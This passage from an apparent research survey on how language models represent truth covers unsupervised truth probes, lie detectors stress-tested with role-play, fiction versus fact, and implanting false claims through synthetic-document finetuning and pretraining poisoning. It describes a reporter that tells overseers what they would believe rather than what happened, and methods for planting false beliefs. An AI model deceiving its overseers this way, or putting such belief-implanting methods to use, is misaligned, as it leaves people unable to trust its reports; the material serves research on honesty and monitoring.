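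The probe then assigns a probability p⁺ to the "Yes" text and p⁻ to the "No" text, and training minimises

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always answering 0.5, so the second term, the confidence loss, is low only when one of the two probabilities is close to zero. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a total loss of 0.25, 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.05, and 1 and 0 give zero.

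Burns and colleagues argued that few features of a model other than truth are likely to be this consistent. If so, a probe with a low loss has probably found truth. Across five models and ten sets of questions, the method was right 71.2 per cent of the time, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers and 83.7 per cent for probes trained with labels. The loss does not determine which side of the probe means "true", so the researchers chose whichever gave the higher accuracy.

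The researchers also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. The accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the probe's accuracy stayed above 80 per cent. This suggests that the model represented the truth while saying something else, but the researchers noticed that correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop.

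### Two probes with perfect scores

Suppose Alice believes that the Earth is flat but is otherwise well informed. One probe tracks truth and another tracks what Alice would say.

| Statement | Probe for truth | Probe for Alice's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| The Earth is round | 1 | 0 |
| The Earth is not round | 0 | 1 |
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France | 0 | 0 |

Within each pair of statements, both probes give probabilities that add up to 1, and the smaller one is zero. Both therefore have a loss of zero, although the first classifies all four statements correctly and the second only two. The second column need not represent Alice's opinion, because a probe that outputs "yes" for questions about cities and "no" for all others would give the same four numbers.

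Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that however one divides a set of questions into two groups, some probe has zero loss and answers "yes" to one group and "no" to the other. For 20 questions, that makes about a million such probes. The proof does not show that a linear probe could express all of them or that training would find them. The probe that training finds depends on what is most prominent in the activations.

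Farquhar and colleagues therefore made other features of the prompts prominent. The probes were meant to classify film reviews as positive or negative, using activations from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. When the researchers ended each prompt with "Banana" or "Shed" at random, the probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many identified the random word perfectly. When the prompt instead included a randomly chosen opinion from an expert called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion rather than the review's sentiment.

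As they point out, the second result might only mean that the probes detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" matched an earlier one. Another experiment avoids that problem because Alice gives no opinion about the text in question. In earlier examples, she misclassifies every text about a company, because she dislikes capitalism, and classifies the rest correctly. Nearly half of the contrast-consistent probes gave Alice's wrong answer for new texts about companies. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting values.

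Adding more rules of consistency, such as that "A and B" is true only if both parts are, would not single out truth, because anyone with coherent beliefs satisfies those rules too. Burns has suggested that a model will have only a few features that satisfy such rules, so researchers could list them and pick out the right one. Farquhar and colleagues expect many, because features for the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people would all help to predict text from the internet. The many-authors view also predicts many such features.

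### Reporting the world or reporting what people believe

Labels solve the problem of Alice if she gets some of the statements wrong, but they don't solve the same problem for mistakes that the labelers share.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an AI system that guards a diamond. One part of the system predicts what a camera will show. Its developers train another part, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, using cases where people can be sure of the answer. This training could produce either of two reporters. A "direct translator" reports what the predictor has inferred about the room. A "human simulator" reports what a person watching the video would conclude.

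If a thief has stolen the diamond and tampered with the camera so well that nobody could tell, the first reporter answers that the diamond is gone, while the second, the human simulator, answers that it is safe. Both give the same answers in the training cases, so they have the same loss. If the people who label those cases make a mistake, the human simulator has the lower loss because it makes the same mistake.

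A truth probe trained on statements about cities has the same ambiguity. The ambiguity is arguably worse for a text predictor than for a system that watches a room, because people's beliefs help produce the text it learns from.

Common misconceptions are one place to look for a difference between truth and something correlated with it. Farquhar and colleagues' probes, trained without labels, did poorly on the TruthfulQA questions with a plain prompt. They did better when the prompt included an instruction to read each question literally and avoid common myths, whether or not it also attributed the answers to the careful Professor Smith. An instruction can evidently change which feature is most prominent, even without a new speaker.

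### Statements that are neither true nor false

A model also processes claims on which its corpus gave it no evidence, but a probe with two classes can only label them true or false. The contrast-consistent loss makes this worse by favoring an arbitrary choice. If a probe assigns a probability of 0.1 to both a claim and its negation because neither has much support, the loss is 0.65, but the loss is zero if it arbitrarily assigns 1 to one of them and 0 to the other.

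Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, used true statements, false statements and statements about things that don't exist, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". They tested 16 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on cities, medicines and definitions of words, with and without "not". Standard probes could return no label when confidence was low, but they often labelled the invented statements true or false with high confidence. Probes trained on one subject also worked poorly on others.

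The researchers' own probe has three classes and examines every token instead of only the last. It transferred better, and its directions for "true" and "false" were nearly unrelated rather than opposite. They scored 1.93 on a scale where 1 means the two directions lie on a single line and 2 means they are unrelated. Adding the "true" direction to a model's activations raised the probability of correct answers relative to random answers. The effect was nearly three times as large as with the difference-of-averages direction that Marks and Tegmark used, though another earlier probe had nearly as large an effect.

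So false and unsupported statements may score low for different reasons, which a single line from false to true would not show. But every unsupported statement contained made-up names, so the probe may have learned to detect unfamiliar words. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad accept that more natural examples are needed. A harder test would use claims about real but obscure villages, where the corpus mentions the village but not the fact.

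### When the model plays a part

In the experiments where models played Darwin and other historical characters, probe scores for the characters' false beliefs hardly rose after light training. Sturgeon and colleagues then looked for a direction that separates falsehoods a character would have believed from ones the character would have rejected. This direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction, so the probe was not simply detecting what the character would say. When challenged, the model defended about 27 per cent of the characters' beliefs that had high probe scores, compared with about 7 per cent of those with low scores.

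The model had only read these test statements, however, not written them. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) had three models answer questions as 15 characters with false beliefs, including a flat-earther, an astronomer who follows Ptolemy and a Party member from George Orwell's *1984*. It paired each false answer with the true one the same model gave as an ordinary assistant.

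Most earlier probes separated the true answers from the false ones well. Every false answer followed a role-play prompt and every true answer followed an ordinary one, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt. In a follow-up test, both answers followed the same role-play prompt, and several probes failed.

Further tests each separated truth from one other property. In the likelihood test, a scoring rule rewarded wrong answers, which made them more probable. In the belief test, the prompt said that a character privately believed something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13. In the compliance test, the model had to put the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the choice was between "(13)" and "[11]".

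The table gives some of the results for Llama 3.3. Each score is the probability that the probe ranks a random true answer above a random false one, so 0.5 is chance and 0 means the probe always ranks the false answer higher.

| What the researchers trained the probe on | Different prompts | Same role-play prompt | Likelihood test | Belief test | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statements about cities and Spanish words | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
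| The same statements as an assistant's replies | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Facts, after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| An assistant's replies, including some under orders to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first four probes scored low in the compliance test because they nearly always ranked the wrong answer in the correct brackets above the correct answer in the wrong brackets. In their training data, a true answer was usually also the answer an obedient assistant would give.

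The probe in the last row is the researchers' own. They added questions to its training data where the prompt ordered the model to answer wrongly, and labelled the answers by whether they were correct. The perfect scores on the last three tests are unsurprising, because this data already separated truth from likelihood and obedience. The 0.98 under a shared role-play prompt is better evidence, because the training data included no characters. Even so, there are probably other properties correlated with truth that nobody has tested yet. In the newer model Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three special tests but scored 0.17 with the shared role-play prompt.

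The new probe may be tracking the assistant's opinion rather than the truth, whichever character is speaking, much as another probe could track Alice's opinion. Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, and they discarded every question that the assistant got wrong. On the remaining questions, the true answer is always the one the assistant would give. Testing the probe on questions that the assistant consistently gets wrong could show which of the two it tracks.

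These experiments also used short exchanges with post-trained models. Von Klinski and colleagues cite other work from 2026 in which a model's representation of truth changed greatly during a conversation.

### Results that would favour each view

A model may represent truth, common belief and the speaker's opinion at once, and a probe's training examples then determine which one the probe finds. Adding one kind of example raised a probe's score from 0.11 to perfect. A probe that follows the facts therefore shows that the model contains that information, but not that it lacks the other two kinds or relies on the facts when it predicts. To compare the five views, researchers would have to alter a base model's activations as well as read them.

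Researchers could use the myth that people use only 10 per cent of their brains to test whether a probe tracks truth in the actual world. The actual-world view would gain support if the probe scored the myth as false in a textbook, an advertisement and a believer's letter, and if moving the activations along the probe's direction changed the model's predictions in all three. Correct scores on questions that most writers in the corpus got wrong would be stronger evidence, because common belief could not explain them.

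A document written by a dishonest salesman could help distinguish the narrated-worlds view from the many-authors view. It would begin with his diary, where he calls the myth nonsense, and continue with his brochure, which presents the myth as fact. If the probe scores the myth as true in the brochure, it is tracking the world the brochure describes. If it scores the myth as false there but as true in a sincere believer's letter, it is tracking what the writer believes.

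Researchers could check the hidden-variable view by adding a probe to the earlier test, which puts false sentences about chemical elements before a question about languages. It would support the view if the same true sentence about a language got a lower probe score after false sentences about elements than after true ones.

To test the sceptical view, researchers could count how often various claims appear in a public training corpus, such as Olmo 3's. If the probe's scores for equally false claims rise with their frequency, and popular myths score higher than rare facts, the probe is probably measuring repetition. The rare facts would have to be ones the model can state when asked, since a fact it never learned would score low on any of the five views.

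## Whether fiction and flagged falsehood are kept apart from fact

Experiments on truth probes mostly use statements without context. In a real corpus, a false statement often comes with a sign that it is fiction or false, such as "a novel" on a title page or a fact-checker's verdict above a rumour. As with sources, a model may recognise such a sign when processing the text and still learn the claim as fact.

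### Ice, snow, fire and yesterday

In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied how models represent events that could or could not happen. They sorted the events into four categories. Chilling a drink with ice is probable, and with snow, improbable. Chilling it with fire is impossible, because it breaks a law of nature. Chilling it with yesterday is inconceivable, because a day is not the kind of thing that can chill a drink in any world.

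The researchers separated two categories with essentially the same method Marks and Tegmark used for truth, but with matched pairs of sentences. They call the average difference in activations between the paired sentences a modal difference vector ("modal" refers to possibility and necessity). To classify a new pair, they checked which sentence's activations lay further along the vector.

The vectors also worked on new sets of sentences, including some that were impossible or inconceivable for different reasons, such as "The laptop bought the teacher." In models with at least 2 billion parameters, they did at least as well as the probability that the model gave to the whole sentence. Results for smaller models were mixed. Sentence probability can be misleading because a word that makes no sense may still fit the topic. For example, "microscope" fits a sentence about who funded scientific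 research better than "traveller" does, though research funded by a traveller is merely unusual and research funded by a microscope makes no sense. The vectors got such pairs right.

By an earlier estimate, the sentences used to find the vectors are about equally rare in ordinary text in all four categories, so their frequency probably does not explain the vectors.

During training, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model first separated inconceivable events from the rest. It then separated probable events from impossible ones, then probable from improbable ones, and finally improbable from impossible ones. These distinctions appeared in the same order from early to late layers and from small to large models. Young children also struggle to tell improbable events from impossible ones.

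People disagree about borderline cases, and the vectors partly predict how much they disagree. The researchers used each sentence's position along three vectors to estimate what share of people would call an event possible. The table shows some of their examples for Gemma 2, a model with 9 billion parameters.

| Someone is about to ... | Estimate from the vectors (%) | Estimate from sentence probability (%) | People who said "possible" (%) |
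|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 99 | 70 | 100 |
| clean a road | 94 | 62 | 97 |
| clean a cloud | 9 | 57 | 5 |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 94 | 59 | 100 |
| stay awake for 5 days | 67 | 63 | 53 |
| stay awake for 5 years | 25 | 60 | 5 |

Some preliminary evidence also suggests that models use the vectors. A smaller Gemma 2 model normally completed "Someone fixed the car with a" with tools such as a screwdriver. When the researchers shifted its activations towards "improbable", its suggestions included a rubber band; towards "impossible", a broken mirror; and towards "inconceivable", a smile.

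"Impossible" here means impossible in our world, although the sentences don't specify which world they describe. This fits the idea that narrated worlds are, by default, close to the actual one. But the vectors do not separate fiction from fact, because most events in realistic novels are possible. A model could correctly classify every event as possible or impossible and still report a fictional murder in Paris as history.

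The default also appeared in stories that four chatbots wrote for *Assessing Language Models' Worldview for Fiction Generation* (Khatun and Brown, 2024). The prompt gave a statement that had to be true in the story, such as that unicorns exist. In every story based on a fictional statement, the thing did not exist until someone went out and discovered it. None of the chatbots described a world where unicorns had always been ordinary animals.

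### Bikini Bottom and Norminsk

A model that keeps fiction apart from fact should give the same answers about real cities after reading about fictional ones. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) tested this with 21 models in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*. They first recorded which true statements each model accepted, such as that Surat is in India. They then put 100 other statements before the question and had the model choose "true", "false" or "neither true nor false".

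In some tests, the 100 statements came from well-known fiction. One was that Bikini Bottom, home of the cartoon character SpongeBob, is in the Pacific Ocean. Other tests used newly invented names, as in "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates."

After the new inventions, the median model stopped accepting about half of the true statements about cities it had previously accepted (51 or 53 per cent, depending on how the researchers made up the names). After the well-known fiction, it stopped accepting 27 per cent, or 17 per cent if the fictional statements were all correct in their stories. For definitions of words, the figures were 49 and 67 per cent after inventions, and 34 and 29 per cent after fiction. The difference between inventions and fiction was less clear for medicines.

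These effects are large, given that nothing about Norminsk contradicts anything about Surat. On the narrated-worlds view, a list of unknown cities is evidence that the document does not describe the actual world. Famous fiction may have less effect because the model already associates Bikini Bottom with one cartoon. But the researchers counted a statement as given up if the model's answer changed to either "false" or "neither", so some of the change may be doubt rather than disbelief. Many of the statements given up were also obscure or ambiguous, such as one about Lima, Ohio.

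Dies and colleagues also retrained a probe with the fictional or invented statements labelled as true. The retrained probe rejected less than 2 per cent of the true city statements it had accepted before, less than 4 per cent of those about medicines and less than 8 per cent of the definitions. This test changes the probe but not the model, so it shows only that true statements remain easy to group together when fictional or invented ones are added to the group.

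They treat fictional statements as neither true nor false, which fits awkwardly with how the probe they used defines "neither". Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, who designed the probe, use that label for statements for which the model's knowledge gives too little support either way. A corpus gives plenty of support for placing Bikini Bottom in the Pacific. A model might well represent that as true in the cartoon, but the probe has no class for statements that are true within a fiction.

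### BERT with and without novels

Prompting a model cannot show what it learned from the fiction in its corpus. In *Generative AI & Fictionality*, Roland and So (2026) therefore trained two versions of BERT, an early Google model that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. Each version trained on 2 billion words, one entirely from Wikipedia and the other three-quarters from Wikipedia and one-quarter from novels.

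On new Wikipedia articles, the Wikipedia-only version predicted 65 per cent of hidden words correctly and the mixed version 63 per cent. On new novels, the Wikipedia-only version predicted 54 per cent and the mixed version 66 per cent. Training on novels lowered the loss by about 1 bit per word on fiction and raised it by about 0.2 bits per word on Wikipedia. The small increase on Wikipedia does not necessarily mean that fiction had corrupted the model's facts, because the mixed version was also trained on less of Wikipedia.

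The novels even helped with some words in Wikipedia articles, including "she", "could", "know" and "something". They did the most harm with names such as "Michelle" and "Ronnie". This makes sense if a model learns general things about people from novels, since the names in novels belong to invented characters.

When the researchers had the mixed version generate 50 sentences, about three quarters contained dialogue or described characters' thoughts and actions, although novels made up only a quarter of its corpus. The Wikipedia-only version wrote in the style of an encyclopaedia, but it sometimes made things up even though its corpus contained no fiction. One of its sentences gives dates in 1902 for elections to the Lok Sabha, the lower house of India's parliament, which did not exist until half a century later.

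The experiment measures how well the models predict words, not whether they mistake fiction for fact. Researchers could test for such mistakes by having both versions fill in facts that popular novels often get wrong.

### Implanting a false claim

The most direct way to study how a model learns a falsehood is to train it on one. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this in *Believe It or Not* with synthetic document finetuning, which means further training on generated documents that all assert a chosen claim. One false claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

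The researchers began with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true, including the reasons for it and its consequences. A language model used this description to write about 40,000 documents, such as news articles, textbook chapters and academic papers. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages, because a model trained on the documents alone tended to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations. In most experiments, they trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, a post-trained model, on one claim at a time.

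Their 24 claims ranged from plausible to absurd. The most plausible concerned events after the model's original training data ended, so nothing in that data could contradict them. Others described conceivable recent events that hadn't happened, or made technical errors, such as saying that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The least plausible, which the researchers called egregious, included the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law (it follows an inverse square law).

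A model can repeat a sentence without using it for anything else, so the researchers also measured how deeply the model held the claim. They had it write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a bakery and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining their ovens. They told it that its recent training had included something false and asked it to answer from first principles. They also had another model argue against the claim for four turns.

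Llama usually applied the implanted claims in these tasks and defended them when challenged, except for some of the egregious ones. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but recognised it as false when told to find the error in a text. Longer reasoning made little difference. Qwen 3, a model trained to reason before answering, noted that 350°F is common advice and still chose 450°F.

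Putting the false claim only in the prompt also changed how Llama did related tasks, but the model often dropped the claim when challenged. Truth probes mostly labelled the false claim true and the fact it replaced false, whether the claim came from training or only from the prompt. At least when the claim was only in the prompt, the probes' labels seem to depend on what the current text presents as true.

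A stricter probe could distinguish most implanted falsehoods from true statements, but not the most plausible ones. Even where it succeeded, it may have detected traces of the generated documents' wording rather than disbelief, since those documents used words for surprise more often than ordinary web pages do.

### Training on documents marked as false

Slocum and colleagues then added a warning to the top of every document. In a short version, they wrote that the document was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also included a summary of the false account and identified which parts were wrong. In another test, they labelled the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan".

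They also tried instructing the model to pretend. In the chat version, the training conversations began with a description of the false account, a statement that it was false and an instruction to act as if it were true. They removed this instruction before testing the model.

| Label on the training text | Plausible claims | Egregious claims |
|---|---|---|
| Warning at the top of a document | Little or no effect | Weaker belief |
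| Longer warning naming the false parts | Little or no effect | Weaker belief |
| Warning inside a chat | No effect | Weaker belief |
| Instruction to pretend, at the top of a document | Weaker belief on one of the harder tests | No belief |
| Instruction to pretend, in a chat | No belief | No belief |

When the researchers asked models directly whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily detected the warning and identified the documents as false. Training on the same documents still led them to adopt the plausible claims. The original Llama also rated many of the documents without warnings as obviously machine-written, but still learned from them.

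The model's prior knowledge seems to have mattered more than the label. On most measures, the probability the model gave to a false answer before training explained about 60 per cent of the variation in how well it learned different claims. A warning apparently helped only where prior knowledge already gave strong grounds to reject the claim. Whether the documents cited real institutions, invented ones or none made no difference, although models in the source-tag experiments did learn less from an unreliable source.

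These results are hard to reconcile with the view that a label should keep a claim out of factual answers. Sceptics can easily explain the plausible claims by saying that the model adopted whatever its training text repeated. The chats are harder for them to explain, because the model also trained on repeated false answers there but did not adopt them.

### Reading a label and learning from labelled text

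A similar gap appears without any training. *Shared Imagination* (2024) gave models paragraphs about invented concepts. When asked whether a concept was real, the models could often tell that it was not. But when answering questions about the same paragraphs, they much less often chose the option stating that the concept did not exist.

The training loss helps to explain the gap in learning. Suppose that documents with a warning state the baking temperature 40,000 times, always as 450°F, and ordinary pages in the same training mix state it 40 times, always as 350°F. A network that ignores the warning does best by giving 450°F a probability of 99.9 per cent everywhere. A network that uses the warning can predict every temperature correctly, but this lowers the average loss by only 0.011 bits per statement.

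If ordinary pages also stated the temperature 40,000 times, ignoring the warning would increase the prediction loss by 1 bit per statement, almost 90 times as much. This uses the same formula that gave the value of a hidden bit for truth. When hardly any text contradicts the flagged documents, "cakes bake at 450°F" and "flagged documents give 450°F" predict the text almost equally well, so training does little to favour the second. A general warning also doesn't help to predict which wrong temperature comes next, so the network still has to learn the number.

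Slocum and colleagues think pretending works because the model takes on a role, and training then changes the role instead of the ordinary assistant. The many-authors view would predict this. This explanation also fits the experiments in which training models to play Darwin hardly changed a probe's truth scores for his false beliefs.

A simpler explanation may be that the instruction to pretend contained the false account, so the model could predict much of each reply from the instruction and had less to learn. But the longer warning also summarised the false account, and models still adopted the plausible claims. To separate the two explanations, researchers could tell the model to play someone misinformed about baking, without giving a temperature in the instruction. If the model still did not adopt 450°F, the role itself would explain the result.

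### Answers that do not reach decisions

The effect of an implanted claim also depends on how researchers measure it. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on 1,000 unflagged false statements per country, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". For comparison, they trained the same models on true statements in the same positions.

In direct tests, the models gave the false capital a higher probability than the true one in 95.8 to 100 per cent of cases. The researchers then used a guessing game to see whether the false capital also affected decisions. Each board shows eight cities, including the true and the false capital. The model cannot see the board and answers seven questions, each asking whether the capital is one of four named cities. Each city has its own pattern of answers, and a fixed rule picks the city whose pattern is closest to the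 model's answers. Any two patterns differ in four places, so a single wrong answer does not change the result.

| Model | False capital preferred in direct tests (%) | False capital picked in the game after true training (%) | After false training (%) | True capital picked after true training (%) | After false training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 100.0 | 6.9 | 21.3 | 56.5 | 34.4 |
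| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 99.4 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 95.8 | 88.4 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 98.6 | 3.1 | 13.4 | 88.1 | 61.7 |
| Qwen3.5 base, 9 billion | 99.6 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 99.4 | 96.1 |
| Kimi-Linear, 48 billion | 95.8 | 2.6 | 6.4 | 84.2 | 78.9 |

Across all eight models, false training raised the share of games that ended with the false capital by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. Other mistakes became more common too. Gemma's accuracy, for example, fell by 26 points, but its choices of the false capital rose by 10.

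The two percentages measure different things. The direct test compares two named capitals, so it counts a slight preference for Berlin the same as near certainty and does not measure how often the model would name Berlin in a free answer. The game is a harder test, because the false capital beats the true one only if at least two or three of the four answers that distinguish them favour it. This error correction does not explain the whole gap between the percentages, however. On a single question that separated the two capitals, the smallest Qwen favoured the false side on 42 per cent of boards after false training, compared with 27 to 29 per cent after true training.

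These claims seem to have been learned less deeply than those of Slocum and colleagues, whose models used the claims they had learned when writing code for an oven. The training text may explain much of the difference, since Tian and Rizoiu repeated short statements built from templates. Slocum and colleagues found that varied documents were hardly better than paraphrases at changing a model's answers to direct questions, but much better at getting it to use the claim elsewhere.

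False statements can also weaken a model's preference for the correct answer without reversing it. After 500 false statements per country, the smallest Qwen still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, but its average preference in those cases had fallen from a factor of nearly 100 million per token to about 1.2.

Retraining on true statements did not always restore the models' performance in the game. In one experiment, the false statements had replaced the true ones, and each false capital was the true capital of another country in the set. After retraining, the models again preferred the true capital in at least 96.4 per cent of direct comparisons, but picked it in only 10.8 per cent of games, slightly below chance. Models that had never seen the false statements picked it in 88.4 per cent of games after the same retraining. The researchers ran this experiment on only one type of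 model, three times.

One study of real misinformation used Facebook posts claiming that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police had actually taken legal action against 183 people, and charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. In 15 of 36 answers about the fires, models trained on the posts said police had made arson arrests, but only seven of those 15 answers gave the number 183. Models trained on corrected versions of the posts made the claim in three answers, and those trained on neutral text made it in one. Rewriting a false document may therefore protect a model better than adding a warning, although no experiment here compares the two directly.

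### From finetuning to pretraining

Finetuning experiments poorly imitate how a base model first learns from its corpus. After the model's main training, they give it thousands of documents about one claim in a short time, with hardly any text that contradicts the claim. In a full corpus, pages with the correct baking temperature would far outnumber a few flagged documents with a wrong one. By the earlier calculation, ignoring the flag would then increase the loss more per flagged document, because the network would mispredict the temperature in nearly all of them.

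A real corpus also contains evidence of how reliable labelled text is. Other pages regularly contradict what novels present as fact, so a model could learn to discount novels, just as models learned to discount an unreliable source tag. The model had no such evidence about the warnings that Slocum and colleagues used, so it had to rely on understanding the words.

Judging by the capital experiments, contrary evidence may help. When Tian and Rizoiu added false statements but kept the true ones, the models still picked the true capital in 88.8 per cent of games before any correction.

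Contrary evidence does not fully protect a model, though. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) reports that false content in 0.1 per cent of a pretraining corpus could change what a model asserts, and that the effect survived post-training. According to *Layer of Truth* (2025), further pretraining on false versions of facts shifted probability from correct to incorrect answers without making the models noticeably less certain. Neither result concerns text marked as false. Models can also present fiction as fact, as GPT-3 did with Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics.

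The training loss suggests that such leaks are most likely when no other text contradicts the fiction. If a novel moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, thousands of other pages place it in Paris, so a network can reduce its loss a lot by treating the novel separately. If the novel invents a flood in a real but obscure village, probably no page contradicts it. The network can then store the flood as an ordinary fact with almost no increase in loss, unless it has learned to treat novels in general as unreliable.

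Whether models learn this from a full corpus is still an open question. A researcher could test this by training networks from scratch on a corpus in which some documents are labelled "false". Unlabelled documents would contradict the labelled ones on half of the subjects, and the labelled documents would be the only source on the other half. If the networks kept the labelled claims about the second half out of their ordinary answers, they would have learned that the label marks a claim as false even when no other document contradicts it. If they repeated those claims, they would have learned only which particular claims other documents contradict.

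## Contested claims, propaganda and answers that depend on the language of the question

When a novel contradicts a well-known fact, most other pages support the fact. In some disputes, the pages are more evenly divided and each side is consistent. Krestnikov's networks did not favor correct algebra when the incorrect solutions followed one coherent rule, but nothing in their corpus indicated whether the next solution would be correct. Text from real disputes usually contains clues to which side wrote it, and the most obvious is its language.

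Facts can settle some disagreements but not others. The question of what Thailand's main religion is has one correct answer, whatever people write. But two governments can agree about whose soldiers hold a peninsula and still disagree about who has sovereignty over it. On either kind of question, a government can fill the corpus with a single message, which makes one side look larger than it is.

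### What the language is worth to a predictor

Suppose 90 per cent of the pages in one language say an island belongs to country A, and 90 per cent in another say it belongs to country B. If the two languages are equally common, a predictor that ignores the language of the page does best by giving each country a probability of one half, and its loss is 1 bit per statement. Taking the language into account lowers the average loss to 0.47 bits. Even if the second language supplies only 1 per cent of the pages, a predictor that ignores language loses an average of about 2.4 extra bits on each statement in that language.

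The language is also much easier to detect than a writer's reliability, since almost every word indicates it. An ideal predictor should therefore answer differently in the two languages, although a person who spoke both would probably give the same answer in both.

### Territorial disputes

Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2023), in *This Land is {Your, My} Land*, introduced BorderLines, a set of 726 multiple-choice questions about 251 disputed territories. They asked models about each territory in English and in the claimants' languages, for example whether Ceuta is a territory of Spain or Morocco. For 161 of the territories, Wikipedia lists a single country in control. The table shows how often models named that country.

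| Model | Asked in the controlling country's language (%) | Asked in a rival claimant's language (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, a base model with 7.1 billion parameters | 71.6 | 36.9 |
| BLOOMZ, the same model trained to follow instructions | 67.1 | 48.9 |
| GPT-4 | 76.9 | 63.2 |
| GPT-4, answering as a UN peacekeeper | 74.6 | 67.7 |
| GPT-4, answering as a citizen of the claimant country | 80.6 | 60.3 |

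The base model's answers depended most on the language, as one would expect of a text predictor. But the researchers scored BLOOM by which country's name it gave the higher probability, and Spanish text probably mentions Spain more often than Morocco whatever the subject. That difference in frequency may account for some of the gap, and asking the same questions about undisputed towns would show how much.

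GPT-4 wrote out its answers, which makes them easier to interpret. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, but most countries still consider it part of Ukraine. When asked in Russian which country Crimea belongs to, GPT-4 named Russia but noted that Ukraine's claim is internationally recognised. When asked in Ukrainian, it named Ukraine and mentioned the annexation. The two answers largely agree on the facts but differ on whether a territory "belongs" to the country that governs it or the one that other states recognise. When GPT-4 answered as a UN peacekeeper, it named Ukraine in both languages. If a model selects a persona from its context, the language and the assigned role are both evidence about who is speaking.

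The language of the question did not always change the answer. GPT-4's answers in Hebrew and Arabic both named Israel, which controls the Golan Heights, and mentioned that other countries recognise the area as Syrian.

### Who invented the radio

Answers from more recent models usually indicate that a question is disputed. In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models, in 12 languages, about 21 disputed inventions and discoveries. Only 4.6 per cent of the answers gave one person all the credit without mentioning a rival or a dispute. The language of the question still affected which names the answers mentioned.

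| Claimant | Associated language | Named when asked in that language (%) | Named when asked in other languages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander Popov (radio) | Russian | 85 | 48 |
| Bi Sheng (printing) | Chinese | 98 | 79 |
| Alberto Santos-Dumont (aeroplane) | Portuguese | 81 | 66 |
| Choe Yun-ui (printing) | Korean | 71 | 59 |
| The Wright brothers (aeroplane) | English | 99 | 98 |
| Isaac Newton (calculus) | English | 100 | 100 |

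These figures show which claims a model mentions, not which it accepts, because a model can name Popov without crediting him with the invention. As a control, the researchers included magnetic resonance imaging, whose main claimants are all associated with English, and language had little or no effect there. The length of a claimant's Wikipedia article in each language did not explain the effect of language, although one article is a poor measure of everything written about a person in that language.

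### The war in Ukraine in 112 languages

*Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on ten pairs of statements about the war, each with one Russian argument and one Ukrainian argument. The score is the average agreement with the Russian statements minus the average agreement with the Ukrainian ones, on a scale from −100 to 100.

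The models leaned towards Ukraine in every language, with scores from −70.5 in Ukrainian to −27.3 in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic (negative scores favour Ukraine). Ukrainian was the outlier, as Russian scored −45.0, close to the average of −47.9 across countries. Countries whose languages had less pro-Ukrainian scores also tended to view Russia more favourably (a correlation of 0.57 across 35 countries) and to give Ukraine less aid relative to the size of their economies (−0.71 across 41 donors).

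Chupilkin suggested that wartime messages may have entered the training text, but did not trace any. In languages with little text online, a model may also understand a statement poorly and give a score near the middle of the scale, which would look like weaker support for Ukraine. This could explain part of the result in Sango, but is unlikely to explain the one in Mandarin (−42.7).

Models' answers differ much less between Western European languages. In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025) tested models on 239 statements from websites that help voters choose a party. In the six models whose answers were stable enough to analyse, they found no significant overall difference on a left–right scale between English and German, French, Spanish or Italian. They then trained two models on party manifestos in English to shift the models' opinions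 to the left or right. The opinions shifted almost equally in all five languages, which would not have happened if the models had a separate set of opinions for each language.

### State media in the corpus

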